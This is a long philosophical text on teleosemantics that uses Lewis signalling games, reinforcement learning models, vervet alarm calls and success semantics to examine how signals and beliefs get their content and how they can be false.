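A strategy therefore spreads when it does better than average. Suppose there is one population of senders and another of receivers, and for now leave out the strategies that ignore the state or the signal. Let *p* be the share of senders who send A in state 1 and B in state 2, and let *q* be the share of receivers who respond to A with act 1 and to B with act 2. These receivers succeed with probability *p*, and the other receivers succeed with probability 1 − *p*. The replicator equation then becomes

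d*q*/d*t* = *q*(1 − *q*)(2*p* − 1)

and, by the same reasoning, d*p*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*q* − 1).

Suppose the receivers are evenly divided, but 60 per cent of senders happen to send A in state 1. Receivers who respond to A with act 1 succeed 60 per cent of the time and the others only 40 per cent, so the first kind spreads. As they become more common, sending A in state 1 succeeds more often too, and both populations move towards the same convention. A small accidental imbalance is enough to start this process, so neither the senders' habit nor the receivers' has to come first.

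Skyrms reports in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games* that almost every starting mixture still evolves to a signalling system, even when it includes strategies that ignore the state or the signal. Pooling is unstable because a few signallers in a pooling population do as well as everyone else against the majority, and better against each other.

Individuals can also learn to signal through reinforcement, much as the rat learned to press the lever. Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues model this with urns in *Learning to signal*. The sender has an urn for each state, which starts with one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has an urn for each signal, which starts with one ball marked 1 and one marked 2. Each player draws a ball at random from the relevant urn, does what it indicates and puts it back. If they succeed, each adds another ball of the same kind to that urn; otherwise the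 urns stay the same.

At first the players succeed half the time. Suppose that in the first round the state is 2, the sender draws A and the receiver draws 2. The next time state 2 occurs, their chance of success is

(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 11/18

or about 61 per cent. In state 1 it has fallen to about 42 per cent, because A now tends to produce the wrong act. But the average of the two has risen slightly, to about 51 per cent, and successes in state 1 are now more likely to come through B. Argiento and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, the players' success rate approaches 100 per cent in the long run. Each of the two conventions is equally likely to emerge.

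### When perfect signalling is not guaranteed

These results assume two equally likely states. If state 1 instead occurs 90 per cent of the time, receivers who always perform act 1 succeed 90 per cent of the time without any information. If half the senders always send A and half always send B, a mutant receiver who responds to the signals will succeed only half the time, so selection removes the mutant. Evolution may then lead either to signalling or to pooling. Pooling becomes more likely as the probabilities become more unequal, but it also lowers the players' success rate less.

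A little mutation can make pooling unstable. Skyrms reports a calculation by Josef Hofbauer and Simon Huttegger for small, equal mutation rates in senders and receivers. Pooling is unstable until the probability of the more common state reaches a threshold between 0.78 and 0.79, above which pooling can persist. If receivers mutate twice as often as senders, pooling is always unstable. Payoffs also matter, since an animal that ignores signs of a rare predator can lose far more than one that misses an ordinary meal.

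A third state creates a different problem, even if all three are equally likely and there are three signals and three acts. In partial pooling, senders use signal 1 for both state 1 and state 2. Some use signal 2 for state 3, while others use signal 3. Receivers respond to signal 1 with a mixture of acts 1 and 2, and to signals 2 and 3 with act 3. They succeed two-thirds of the time. They would do better if senders used signal 2 for state 2 and receivers responded with act 2. But a sender who switched alone would get act 3 in response, and a receiver who switched alone would fail because senders use signal 2 for state 3.

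Huttegger (2007) showed in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning* that evolution can lead to partial communication of this kind with positive probability. In simulations by Kevin Zollman, it happened in 4.7 per cent of runs. Skyrms had called the emergence of meaning a "moral certainty" in 1996, but conceded after these results that he was wrong. With mutation added at a rate of 1 or 0.1 per cent, every simulated population came to signal almost perfectly, but a full mathematical analysis is difficult.

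Argiento and colleagues had left open whether reinforcement could also produce partial pooling with three states. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that it can. They showed that with any number of equally likely states and any number of signals, the expected payoff rises on average over time, but the players may still settle on a system in which two signals mean the same thing or one signal covers several states.

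*On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler, 2026) found that standard learning algorithms reliably reach strict equilibria in a broad range of signalling games, but don't reliably reach non-strict ones. This favours signalling in Lewis's original game, though not in every variant. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) shows that pooling can also become a strict equilibrium if one state is more likely, one signal is costly to send and listening is costly.

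### How much a signal changes the probabilities

To describe what signals mean in these games, Skyrms uses information theory. *The flow of information in signaling games* presents a signal's informational content as a generalisation of the ordinary idea of a proposition. For each state S, the content of a signal M includes the number

log₂ [P(S | M) / P(S)]

A signal's full content is a list of numbers, one for each state. The number is positive if the signal makes that state more probable, negative if it makes it less probable, and zero if it makes no difference.

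Suppose the two states are equally likely and the sender uses A only in state 1. For state 1 the number is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. For state 2 it is minus infinity, because the signal reduces that state's probability to zero. If A goes with state 1 only 80 per cent of the time, the numbers are

- state 1: log₂(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.68
- state 2: log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ −1.32

On Skyrms's account, a signal has propositional content when it rules out at least one state. Its content is that one of the remaining states holds. So a signal sent only in state 1 means "state 1", and a signal sent in both states 1 and 2 but in no others means "state 1 or state 2".

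Birch shows in *Propositional content in signalling systems* that Skyrms's definition of propositional content, like Dretske's strict definition of indicating, leaves no room for false signals. A signal's content rules out a state only if that state has zero probability given the signal, and Skyrms identifies probabilities with frequencies in the population. So senders never send a signal in a state that its content rules out. The signal that is right 80 per cent of the time cannot be false either, because it rules out neither state and so has no propositional content.

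We could try to fix this by treating a state as ruled out once its probability falls below, say, 1.5 per cent. Birch follows Dretske in rejecting this kind of solution. A signal might make each of two claims 99 per cent probable but their conjunction only 98 per cent probable, so it would carry the information that each claim is true but not that both are.

*The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information* (Isaac 2018) defends an account like Skyrms's as an adequate theory of natural meaning, the sense in which smoke means fire. A theory of natural meaning doesn't have to allow for falsehood, but a theory of representation does if representations must be able to misrepresent. The measure also doesn't depend on whether a signal is useful. Signals carry as much information when the receiver always performs the wrong act, as in the combinations with a payoff of 0, as they do in a perfect convention.

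Birch's own solution uses separating equilibria, in which each state has its own signal. A signal's propositional content depends on the information it would carry at the nearest separating equilibrium, not on what it carries now. The signal that is right 80 per cent of the time would mean "state 1" if senders use it only in state 1 at the nearest such equilibrium, and it would be false the other 20 per cent of the time. This allows for error, but some games have no separating equilibrium, and in others "nearest" can be ambiguous. Birch accepts that in ambiguous cases there may be no fact about which equilibrium is nearest.

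Birch prefers this to an appeal to function because a sender who misleads a receiver may be functioning properly. That is a good objection to treating every false signal as a malfunction in the sender. But functions can help determine content without implying that every error is a malfunction, as the example of the laboratory frog shows.

### Functional content

Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, accept informational content but add a second kind, functional content. This depends on which states help to keep a signal in use through the payoffs they bring. A signal has functional content only if selection or learning maintains the system at an equilibrium, and only if receivers respond to the signal differently from at least one other signal. We can then find its content in three steps:

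1. Calculate each player's baseline, which is the average payoff when the receiver makes the best choice that ignores the signals.
2. Find the states in which the sender sometimes sends the signal and the response gives both players more than their baselines.
3. Weight each of these states by its probability given the signal, multiplied by the smaller of the two players' gains. Scale the weights so that they add up to 1.

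In Lewis's simplest game the baseline is ½. If senders use A only in state 1 and receivers respond with act 1, both players gain ½ above the baseline, so A means "state 1". The two kinds of content agree in this case, but they can differ when there are too few signals. Shea and colleagues consider three equally likely states and only two signals, with the same payoffs for both players:

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
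|---|---|---|---|
| **State 1** | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| **State 2** | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| **State 3** | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The players do best if the sender uses signal A in states 1 and 2 and signal B in state 3, and the receiver responds to A with act 1 and to B with act 3. Without signals, the receiver does best by always performing act 3, for an average payoff of (2 + 0 + 10)/3 = 4. Signal A carries the information "state 1 or state 2", but its functional content is just "state 1", because act 1 yields only 4 in state 2, which is no better than the average payoff without signals.

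This result seems wrong because it implies that A is false whenever the sender uses it in state 2, although both players want the same thing and are doing as well as two signals allow. Shea and colleagues don't count A as false in this case, but their definition seems to imply that it is. A small change in the payoffs would also remove the error. If the payoff for act 1 in state 2 were 4.1, that state would contribute slightly to the content, and A would mean "state 1 or state 2". The weights would hardly change, from (1, 0, 0) to about (0.97, 0.03, 0), so they may be a better guide to A's content than the verbal summary.

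### Deception

False signals are more plausible when the players' interests conflict. In another of their examples, males are of high or low quality and always prefer to mate, while females prefer to mate only with high-quality males. The payoffs, before any cost of signalling, are:

| | Female mates | Female refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **High-quality male** | male 2, female 2 | male 1, female 1 |
| **Low-quality male** | male 2, female 0 | male 1, female 1 |

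Displaying reduces a male's payoff by ¼ if he is of high quality and by ½ if he is of low quality. At one equilibrium, all high-quality males and a third of low-quality males display. Females accept half of the males that display and refuse the rest. These figures imply that a quarter of all males are of high quality, so among 200 males, 50 of each quality would display.

No player can gain by changing strategy alone. A low-quality male who displays receives (½ × 2) + (½ × 1) − ½ = 1 on average, the same as if he did not display. A female who accepts a displaying male receives (½ × 2) + (½ × 0) = 1 on average, the same as if she refused him. High-quality males do better by displaying, because displaying reduces their payoff by less.

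On Skyrms's measure, the display carries 1 bit of information about high quality, since it raises the probability from ¼ to ½, and about −0.58 bits about low quality. It rules out neither quality, so it has no propositional content. But its functional content is "high quality", because only mating with a high-quality male gives both sender and receiver a payoff above their baseline of 1. The 50 displays out of 100 that come from low-quality males are therefore false. Shea and colleagues count a false signal as deception if it leads the receiver to act in a way that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. On average, 25 of the false displays do this, and the other 25 are only attempted deception.

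The low-quality males that display aren't malfunctioning, so the account answers Birch's objection. It also explains how a signal can keep its content when half its uses are false. False displays work only because enough of the others are true. If more low-quality males displayed, females would do better to refuse every male, and displaying would then do males more harm than good.

Skyrms counts some other cases as deception that Shea and colleagues do not. In one, the sender uses the same signal in states 1 and 2. The receiver responds with an act that gives the sender a payoff of 10 and the receiver 8 in either state. If the receiver knew the exact state, it could choose an act that gave it 10 but gave the sender only 2. Skyrms calls this deception partly because the signal raises the probability of a state that doesn't hold. But an imprecise signal can do that even when the players' interests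 are identical. Shea and colleagues more plausibly describe the sender as withholding information, because the signal's functional content, "state 1 or state 2", is always true.

Signals can carry information even when the sender and receiver have conflicting interests. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, found that this can happen even when the two rank the receiver's acts in opposite orders in every state.

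Functional content is difficult to assign when the players benefit in different states. Suppose a safe act always pays each player 2. The sender sends signal A in states 1 and 2, which are equally likely, and the receiver responds with a risky act that pays 5 to the sender alone in state 1 and 5 to the receiver alone in state 2. Each player averages 2.5, more than the safe act pays, so both benefit from A. But they never both gain in the same state, so A has no shared functional content. Shea and colleagues suggest giving A separate contents for the sender and the receiver, or treating "state 1 or state 2" as a single state. They have no general rule for when to combine states, and combining them too freely would make every case of partial pooling look like perfect signalling.

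### The games and Millikan's theory

Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, present Millikan's theory in the terms of sender-receiver games, with the producer as sender and the consumer as receiver. Functional content resembles the condition that explains a consumer's past successes, and in both cases a signal can often be false without losing its content. Skyrms notes that signals carry information about the receiver's act as well as the state of the world, which fits Millikan's idea that simple signals both describe the world and direct action.

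Functional content depends on the players' current equilibrium, so signals would lose it immediately if a change in the environment destroyed that equilibrium. On Millikan's theory, the signals could keep their content for a while, because their functions come from past successes. The games also explain how a sender and receiver come to be adapted to each other, which Millikan takes for granted in her four-step procedure.

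Simple sender-receiver games leave out the mapping rules that let a bee perform a new dance with a new meaning. Each signal in these games has to acquire its meaning separately, through its own use. Shea and colleagues therefore regard functional content as a simpler relative, or perhaps a precursor, of the content of human language and thought.

The games also don't resolve the dispute about the frog, because the modeler chooses the states. We could treat the frog's eye as the sender and its tongue-control system as the receiver, with "fly" and "no fly" as the two states. The signal would then mean "fly", but only because we didn't include "small, dark, moving thing" as a state. William Harms avoids choosing outside states by describing the game using only the sender's sensory states and the payoffs that follow from them. Even so, we would need a further reason to say that the signal represents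 something in the outside world and not just a pattern of stimulation at the eye.

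## Whether content requires reliable tracking

In the mating game described by Shea and colleagues, the display means "high quality" even though half the males that display are low quality. A signal that is almost always wrong is a harder case. On Millikan's theory, it could keep its content because Normal conditions may have been rare. Dretske's theory is much stricter, since indication requires certainty.

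Shea (2008), reviewing Millikan's book *Varieties of Meaning*, reports her objection that animals can seldom rely on perfect correlations. The correlations they do rely on usually hold only in certain areas and for limited periods, and have exceptions even there, so the strength of a correlation depends on where and when we count. Millikan proposes counting wherever the reason for the correlation still applies. For example, your mother's face will still be a sign of her presence next year because faces change slowly. An animal doesn't need to know where such a correlation stops holding, as long as it mostly lives where the correlation holds.

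### How often an alarm can be false

Papineau imagines vervet monkeys that give the eagle call so readily that clouds and aeroplanes cause most of the calls. Real young vervets make similar mistakes. Withrington notes that they give eagle alarms for many birds that are not birds of prey, and that they improve with age. Frequent false alarms can be worth tolerating, because a needless glance upwards does a monkey very little harm and missing an eagle may be fatal.

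Let *p* be the probability that an eagle is near, given an alarm. Let *B* be the benefit of looking up when there is an eagle, and *C* the cost of looking up when there is not. Looking up pays on average if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

If *B* is 100 and *C* is 1, the threshold is 1/101, or just under 1 per cent. If only 2 alarms in 100 are true, a monkey that looks up every time gains 200 from the true alarms and loses 98 from the false ones, so it is 102 better off than if it had ignored them all.

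The call is then false 98 times in 100. On a consumer-based theory it still means "eagle", because the two true alarms provide all the benefit and the false ones only reduce it. Papineau concludes that being false is not part of the call's function, however often the call is false.

But the call can't be unrelated to eagles. Suppose a monkey lives through 10,000 moments and an eagle is near in 10 of them. Its payoff depends on when it looks up:

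| When the monkey looks up | Looks with an eagle near | Needless looks | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always | 10 | 9,990 | −8,990 |
| At 400 alarms, 8 of them true | 8 | 392 | 408 |
| At 400 random moments, on average | 0.4 | 399.6 | about −360 |

Only 2 per cent of the alarms are true, but an alarm makes an eagle 20 times as likely as it is at a random moment. If the alarms did not change the probability at all, responding to them would just mean looking up at random. Whenever looking up at random pays, looking up all the time pays more, and whenever it doesn't pay, never looking up is better. To beat both of these policies, the alarm must satisfy

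P(eagle | no alarm) < *C*/(*B* + *C*) < P(eagle | alarm)

In the example, the probability of an eagle is about 0.02 per cent without an alarm and 2 per cent with one, and the threshold lies between them. Raising the probability is therefore necessary but not sufficient. If eagles were nearby more than 1 per cent of the time even without an alarm, the monkeys would do best to look up constantly.

A more accurate alarm can also be less useful. Suppose more cautious callers gave only 40 alarms, 4 of them true. Then 10 per cent of their alarms would be true instead of 2 per cent, but the payoff would fall from 408 to 400 − 36 = 364, because they would miss four more eagles.

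### Three senses of tracking

When philosophers say that a state must track what it represents, they may mean any of three things:

1. *Past match:* the condition held on the occasions that led selection to favour the use of the state.
2. *Raised probability:* the condition is more probable when the state occurs than when it does not.
3. *Usual truth:* the condition holds on most of the occasions when the state occurs.

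The eagle alarm meets the first two requirements but not the third. A signal can also be usually true without raising the probability of what it represents. If monkeys made some call at random and it meant "no eagle is near", it would be true 999 times in 1,000, but no monkey could learn anything from it. A signal that matched a condition in the past need not have raised its probability either. Oxygen was present whenever an ancestral frog caught a fly, but the signal from the frog's eye did not raise the probability that oxygen was present.

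Millikan's and Papineau's definitions of content require only a past match, not a raised probability, although the calculation shows that a raised probability is usually needed to explain why selection favoured responding to a signal. Shea has proposed adding a requirement of this kind to explain why true representations help their users succeed. Millikan's later work comes close to this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued in 2017 that representations produced in the Normal way always carry natural information about what they represent. Neither proposal requires a signal to be true most of the time.

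Shea and colleagues define functional content as requiring a match between the signal and the world that helps maintain the signal's use at the current equilibrium. The signal may still be false most of the time. Neander requires that the represented condition caused the state on the occasions that drove selection. That causal link normally makes the state evidence for the condition, but something else could cause the state more often.

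Dretske's theory implies all three, but only for the period in which a state acquires its function. After that, the state can be wrong any number of times. The eagle alarm is therefore a problem for Dretske if clouds set it off from the beginning, because then it never indicated eagles. Dretske could say that the channel conditions exclude clouds and aeroplanes, but he would need a reason to exclude them other than that they cause false alarms.

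### Errors of the same kind every time

The eagle alarm is usually false, but some alarms must have been true for selection to favour looking up. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, considers states that occur consistently but are never true. She compares them to an aptitude test that reliably gives the same student about the same score but might be measuring hours of preparation or parents' income instead of aptitude. Similarly, a state might respond consistently to one property while representing another that nothing has.

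Colour vision may be an example of what Mendelovici calls reliable misrepresentation. Some philosophers think that objects do not have the colours we see them as having. If they are right, a ripe tomato does not have the redness we see in it, and we make the same mistake with every ripe tomato. The mistake would still be useful. You could find your car in a car park by looking for something red, because the car only needs to look the same each time.

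The original definition of reliable misrepresentation required only that most uses of a state be false. Artiga pointed out that this might include overcautious danger signals. Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, therefore requires that all uses be false, which excludes the eagle alarm.

The argument against teleosemantics runs as follows:

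1. Suppose a state represents a property P but occurs in the presence of a different property, Q, and never in the presence of P.
2. Because the state responds to Q consistently, it is useful for recognising objects and telling them apart. It was probably useful to our ancestors for the same reason.
3. In that case, its match with Q explains why selection favoured it, and P played no part.
4. So on a teleosemantic theory the state represents Q after all, and it is usually true.

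In the colour example, Q might be the way a surface reflects light. Our experiences would then correctly represent how surfaces reflect light, so they could not all be mistaken. Mendelovici objects that a theory of content should not settle whether objects are coloured.

The theory does allow some states that are never true. A thought about unicorns could get its content from simpler representations, such as those of horses and horns. Mendelovici also imagines that, by chance, nectar never lies in a certain direction from any beehive. If something regularly caused bees to dance for that direction, the mapping rule would give those dances a content, and they would all be false. But the dances would not help the bees find nectar. The argument is about what Mendelovici calls clean cases, where a state is always false but also useful, stable over generations and firmly connected to something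 in the world.

Artiga agrees that teleosemantics rules out clean cases, but denies that this is a problem. If a state represents whatever explains its selection, then of course it can't fail to represent that. It is also unsurprising that the represented property must have existed, since a property that never existed could not have helped an organism's ancestors.

Mendelovici answers that a consequence can be unacceptable even if it follows directly from a theory. Mendelovici's example is an imaginary "I'm Psychic Theory", on which a person imagines something if and only if it is true. Someone who accepted this theory would find it trivial that whatever they imagine is true, but that would not make imagination a good way to predict the future. We normally find out whether a property exists by working out what would count as an example and then looking for one. According to Mendelovici, teleosemantics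 would let us skip this and infer that colours exist, or once existed, from the usefulness of our experiences of them.

This comparison seems unfair to Artiga. We can tell what we are imagining without knowing whether it is true, but on a teleosemantic theory we can't tell what a state represents just by being in it. We would first have to look in the world for the property that explained the state's selection. The theory therefore doesn't let us conclude that colours exist without that investigation.

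The remaining disagreement is about whether experience itself reveals what it represents. If it does, and experience represents tomatoes as having a property that no surface has ever had, then teleosemantics assigns experience the wrong content. But Papineau denies that the conscious character of a state determines its content. On his view, how red looks to us can't show that our experience represents anything other than a way of reflecting light.

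Mendelovici also has an argument that doesn't depend on colour. Our sense of heaviness helps us tell objects apart, but it also leads us to expect that something hard to lift on Earth will be hard to lift on the Moon. This mistake would make sense if the feeling represented heaviness as a property of the object alone, even though it responds to a relation between the object and other objects. Mendelovici says only that this explanation might be right, and that a theory of content shouldn't rule it out in advance.

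Artiga replies that teleosemantics allows some explanations of this kind, because it allows reliable misrepresentation in some unclean cases. Mendelovici answers that it allows such misrepresentation only where selection has not had time to change the content, although the explanation seems just as good when the pattern has lasted many generations. A better reply may be that the mistake about the Moon lies in our reasoning. The feeling could correctly represent how hard the object is to lift here, and we could then wrongly infer that it would be just as hard to lift anywhere. This explains the same behaviour without an error in perception, so the example doesn't show that we need clean cases.

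### When the environment changes

Both sides agree that a useful signal can become false every time it is used if the environment changes. Suppose a troop of vervets moves to an island with no eagles, but clouds still set off the eagle call. The probability of an eagle given an alarm is now zero. On Millikan's theory the call still means "eagle", because eagles explain why the monkeys' ancestors benefited from looking up. The call now tracks eagles in only one of the three senses, which is that it matched them in the past.

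This situation is unlikely to last. Each look now lowers a monkey's fitness by 1 and brings no benefit, so selection would favour monkeys that ignored the call. The call might instead acquire a new use. For example, the winds that bring the clouds might also bring down branches, which monkeys can dodge if they look up. If this benefit keeps the response in the population, the call will eventually mean something like "falling branch".

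Mendelovici argues that reliable misrepresentation caused by a changed environment is unstable because a state that responds consistently to something tends to be useful. After enough selection, its content, according to the theory, becomes whatever explains its new usefulness. To explain a lasting error about colour this way, we would have to suppose that our ancestors' world was coloured and has since lost its colours. Even then, our descendants' experiences would come to represent how surfaces reflect light.

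How soon the call's content changes depends on which past selection determines its function. If only recent selection counts, the call stops meaning "eagle" once the troop's encounters with eagles are no longer recent. This could happen before falling branches have affected selection, leaving the call without content for a time. If selection at any time counts, the call could keep its old content after acquiring the new one, so a single alarm could be false about eagles but true about branches. The call's functional content would disappear first, as soon as looking up stopped being beneficial.

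Learning can shorten the delay. If an experimenter disconnects the lever in the trained rat's cage, the tone will at first still make the rat press it, but no food will come. On Shea's theory, the rat's tone-state still represents that the lever is on. Further training could give the state a new use, and so a new content, within the rat's lifetime.

A biologist who reached the island soon after the vervets would therefore need to know where they came from to work out what their calls represent. Recordings of what set off the calls would show clouds and no eagles. The monkeys' habit of looking up would suggest a danger from above, but nothing on the island would reveal that the danger had been eagles.

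## Why true beliefs tend to bring success

A vervet gains from looking up at an eagle call only when the call is true. Something similar seems to hold for human beliefs. A hungry person who goes to the fridge believing there is food in it will usually get something to eat if the belief is true, and usually stay hungry if it is false. Some theories explain this by defining a belief's content in terms of successful action. Critics object that truth then can't explain success, because success is already part of the definition.

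### Success semantics and desires

In 1927 the philosopher Frank Ramsey discussed a chicken that refuses to eat a certain kind of caterpillar. Refusing is useful if and only if the caterpillars are poisonous, and Ramsey suggested that this makes the chicken's behaviour a belief that they are poisonous. In 1990 J. T. Whyte extended the idea to all beliefs. He proposed that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that, when the belief and any desire together cause an action, the action will fulfil that desire. Philosophers call theories of this kind success semantics.

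The principle explains beliefs in terms of desires, so it would be circular to explain desires in terms of beliefs. Papineau avoids the circle by starting with the function of desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "desire-first" theory, and it has two steps:

1. A desire's content is the effect that past selection favoured it for producing. The selection can be natural selection or learning through reward.
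2. A belief's content is the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires it works with.

Suppose my desire for food has the function of getting me food, and it combines with a belief to send me to the fridge. Going there will satisfy the desire if there is food in the fridge, so the belief represents that there is food in the fridge. Other defenders of success semantics explain what beliefs represent in roughly this way, but they think we can understand what a desire aims at without biology.

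The first step has trouble with some desires. A desire for sunny weather can't help bring about sunny weather, and a desire to bury a broken iPhone under a magnolia tree never benefited anyone's ancestors. Papineau could reply that such desires combine concepts that already have content from their role in simpler beliefs and desires. This is plausible for the iPhone desire, but he would need to explain how the simpler states give each concept its content.

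### What guarantees success?

The second step has a problem even in the fridge example, because the truth of a single belief doesn't guarantee that I will eat. I also need to be right about where the fridge is. Papineau's solution is to apply the principle to whole sets of beliefs and then compare the sets. Suppose I act on beliefs A and B when I go to get a snack, and succeed if there is food in the fridge and the fridge is in the kitchen. When I go to clean the fridge, I act on B and C, and succeed if the fridge is in the kitchen and there is a sponge by the sink. The two actions share belief B and the condition that the fridge is in the kitchen, so B's content is that the fridge is in the kitchen. A's content must then be that there is food in the fridge. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, compares the method to solving simultaneous equations.

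But an action can fail even when all the beliefs behind it are true. In Nanay's example, someone correctly believes that there are cookies in the cupboard, but the cupboard is locked. The person has no belief about the lock, so no false belief explains the failure. Whyte answered that people act only if they also believe that nothing will get in their way. Nanay objects that this answer fails on either reading of the extra belief. If it is a belief people need in order to act, they need only believe that the action has a chance of succeeding, and that can be true even if the action fails. If it is defined as whatever further belief must be true to guarantee success, then the principle that true beliefs guarantee success is true but trivial.

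Simon Blackburn drops the guarantee of success and proposes that a belief's truth condition is what explains the success of actions based on it when they do succeed. The cookies can then be part of the content even though a locked door sometimes keeps people from them. This is close to Millikan's theory, which appeals to the condition that explains past successes. Blackburn's proposal also has the problem of background conditions, since an unlocked door is part of the explanation whenever someone gets a cookie.

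Nanay gives up the guarantee too, and applies the theory only to the states that guide action most directly. To grasp an apple, I have to represent its position and size, among other things. Nanay argues that such states aren't beliefs. People who throw a basketball while wearing goggles that shift their view learn to hit the basket, but when they take the goggles off, they miss again until they readjust. The state that guides their throwing changes even though their beliefs about where the basket is stay the same.

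On Nanay's theory, such a state represents the condition that makes its action more likely to succeed, whatever else is in the agent's mind. Being right about the apple's position makes both reaching for it and grasping it more likely to succeed. The relevant action is grasping, since reaching is only part of it. Lifting is excluded because someone with the wrong idea about how to lift apples might fail even when right about the apple's position.

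González de Prado Salas (2018) argues in *Still Unsuccessful* that Nanay's version still cannot deal with unforeseen obstacles. For example, an apple is easier to grasp if nobody has glued it to the table. The absence of glue raises the probability of success whatever the agent is thinking, so it seems to meet Nanay's definition. The theory could borrow Shea's answer about oxygen and the frog, and count only conditions specific to the state. This would exclude the absence of glue, because an apple is no more likely to be free of glue when I represent its position than when I don't. But the theory would then depend on more than the conditions for success.

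### What truth explains

Papineau argues that we don't need content to explain how a person's body moves. We could explain each movement by the brain states that caused it, without mentioning anything outside the head. Content becomes useful when we want to explain results in the world. If I believe that there are lobsters in a bay, I will put my traps there whether or not the belief is true. But if it is true, I will also catch lobsters.

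Theories based on success explain why true beliefs tend to bring success. If a belief's content is the condition under which acting on it works, then acting on true beliefs will tend to work. A theory that identified content only by what causes a belief would need a further explanation of why truth is useful.

### Is the explanation empty?

In a play by Molière, a medical student says that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which is just a power to make people sleep. Peter Godfrey-Smith suggested in 1996 that theories based on success have a similar problem, and *Consumers need information* (Shea, 2007) developed the objection. If "true" means roughly "such that acting on it succeeds", then a belief's truth can't explain why acting on it succeeded.

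Shea allows that the truth of a person's belief explains a little about why they succeeded, since it rules out luck or somebody else stepping in. But Shea argues that, on Millikan's theory, truth otherwise only places this success in a pattern with earlier ones, without explaining why true representations lead to success.

Artiga, in *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity*, replies that the theory defines content by past successes, not by the one we want to explain. A trait that selection favoured can be harmful now, as elephants' tusks are when they attract poachers. Likewise, a representation can have its content because of what helped the animal's ancestors, whether or not acting on it succeeds today. Artiga adds that a bee's dance can be true even if no bee has performed it before, so calling it true can't just mean that it repeats an earlier success.

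Past successes need explaining too. Artiga answers that content at any time depends on what happened before then. This implies that the first successes came before there was any content, so truth can't explain them. That seems acceptable, because the presence of food or the absence of a predator can explain them.

Another of Artiga's points seems to answer the comparison with opium. My belief is true if it represents food in the fridge and there is food in the fridge. The second condition is a fact about the fridge that helps explain how I got something to eat. Saying that opium has a dormitive virtue, by contrast, doesn't identify anything in opium that causes sleep.

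Minimalists about truth can also give this answer. They think that calling a belief true adds nothing to the claim that things are as the belief represents them. *Truths are Valuable, Truth isn't* (auf der Straße, 2013) defends minimalism in a discussion of true belief and success. For a minimalist, the food in the fridge explains my meal and the lobsters explain my catch. "True beliefs bring success" is a convenient generalisation over many such explanations. It has content, but it doesn't explain why people so often go to the fridge when there is food in it.

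### Adding information

Shea's solution in 2007 was to add an information requirement to Millikan's theory. A state R represents a condition C only if R carries information about C, which means that

P(C | R) > P(C | not R)

within some region and period, and for a natural reason, such as a causal link. This information must also help to explain why the system that uses R exists today. Shea keeps the requirement that C explains the consumer's past successes. The definition of information doesn't mention success, so a claim about content now includes something independent of the success we want to explain.

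Artiga doubts that this is enough. Male *Photinus* fireflies approach the flashes of females, but predatory *Photuris* fireflies imitate the flashes and eat the males that come. The state that a flash produces in a male's brain therefore makes both a mate and a predator more probable. It also carries the same information whether it is true or false on a given occasion, so the information can't explain why one male finds a mate and another gets eaten.

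This objection is right about single occasions, but the information can still explain how often males succeed. Suppose that 90% of flashes come from females. A male that approaches flashes will find a female 90% of the time, whereas one that flies about at random may rarely find one. The information explains why the first male succeeds so often, even though the presence of a female explains each success. Millikan makes a similar distinction in a reply to Shea. She argues that simple representational systems need natural information, though of a different kind from Shea's, but that we can explain success by truth without mentioning information.

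Artiga also objects that new representations might not carry information. Suppose a bee performs a dance for the first time and there is no nectar at the place it represents. That dance has never occurred together with nectar at that place, so Shea's theory seems to imply that the dance has no content, when the dance should count as false. Shea could require a correlation between the whole range of dances and the places they represent, rather than one for each dance. The new dance would then have content because dances in general make nectar at the corresponding place more probable.

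### Choosing the fuller bucket

Shea's later theory, with its conditions of robustness, stabilisation and exploitable relations, relies less on a single signal and a single response. In an example from *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), a monkey has to choose between two buckets of objects and gets a reward for choosing the fuller one. Training makes choosing the fuller bucket count as a success. In the monkey's brain, the activity of one group of neurons correlates with the number of objects in one bucket, and the activity of another group with the number in the other. The brain compares the two levels of activity, and the monkey reaches for the bucket whose neurons are more active.

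Suppose there are 8 objects on the left and 5 on the right. If both groups of neurons represent the numbers correctly, the monkey chooses the left bucket and gets its reward. If the first group represents only 4 objects, the monkey chooses the right bucket and fails, and we can trace the failure to the first group's representation. The same explanation works for 3 objects against 6, or any other pair of numbers the monkey can tell apart. The successes may involve different patterns of firing and different arm movements, but in each case the monkey represents both numbers well enough to compare them.

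The monkey in this example can also succeed when its representations are wrong. If it represents the 8 objects as 7 and the 5 as 4, it still chooses the fuller bucket. On Shea's theory, a representation's content depends on its part in a process that has worked for many pairs of numbers, so the success of the action it leads to is not enough to make it true. This makes the charge of emptiness harder to sustain.

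### Why most beliefs might be true

None of this shows that most beliefs are true. Theories based on past success explain why true instances of a type of belief or signal were useful, but those instances may have been rare, as with the vervets' eagle call. To explain why someone's beliefs about what is in the fridge are usually true, we have to consider how the person forms them, for example by looking inside or remembering what they bought. Shea's information requirement helps only a little, since even a call with as many false alarms as the vervets' can satisfy it.

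### Beliefs about quarks

Ramsey did not intend the account to cover beliefs that people express in words, and it is least convincing for beliefs remote from action. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, quarks affect survival, since everything an animal eats contains them. But they are everywhere, so no ancestor did better by acting differently depending on whether quarks were present. Things that don't exist or lie in the future cannot have affected anyone's ancestors.

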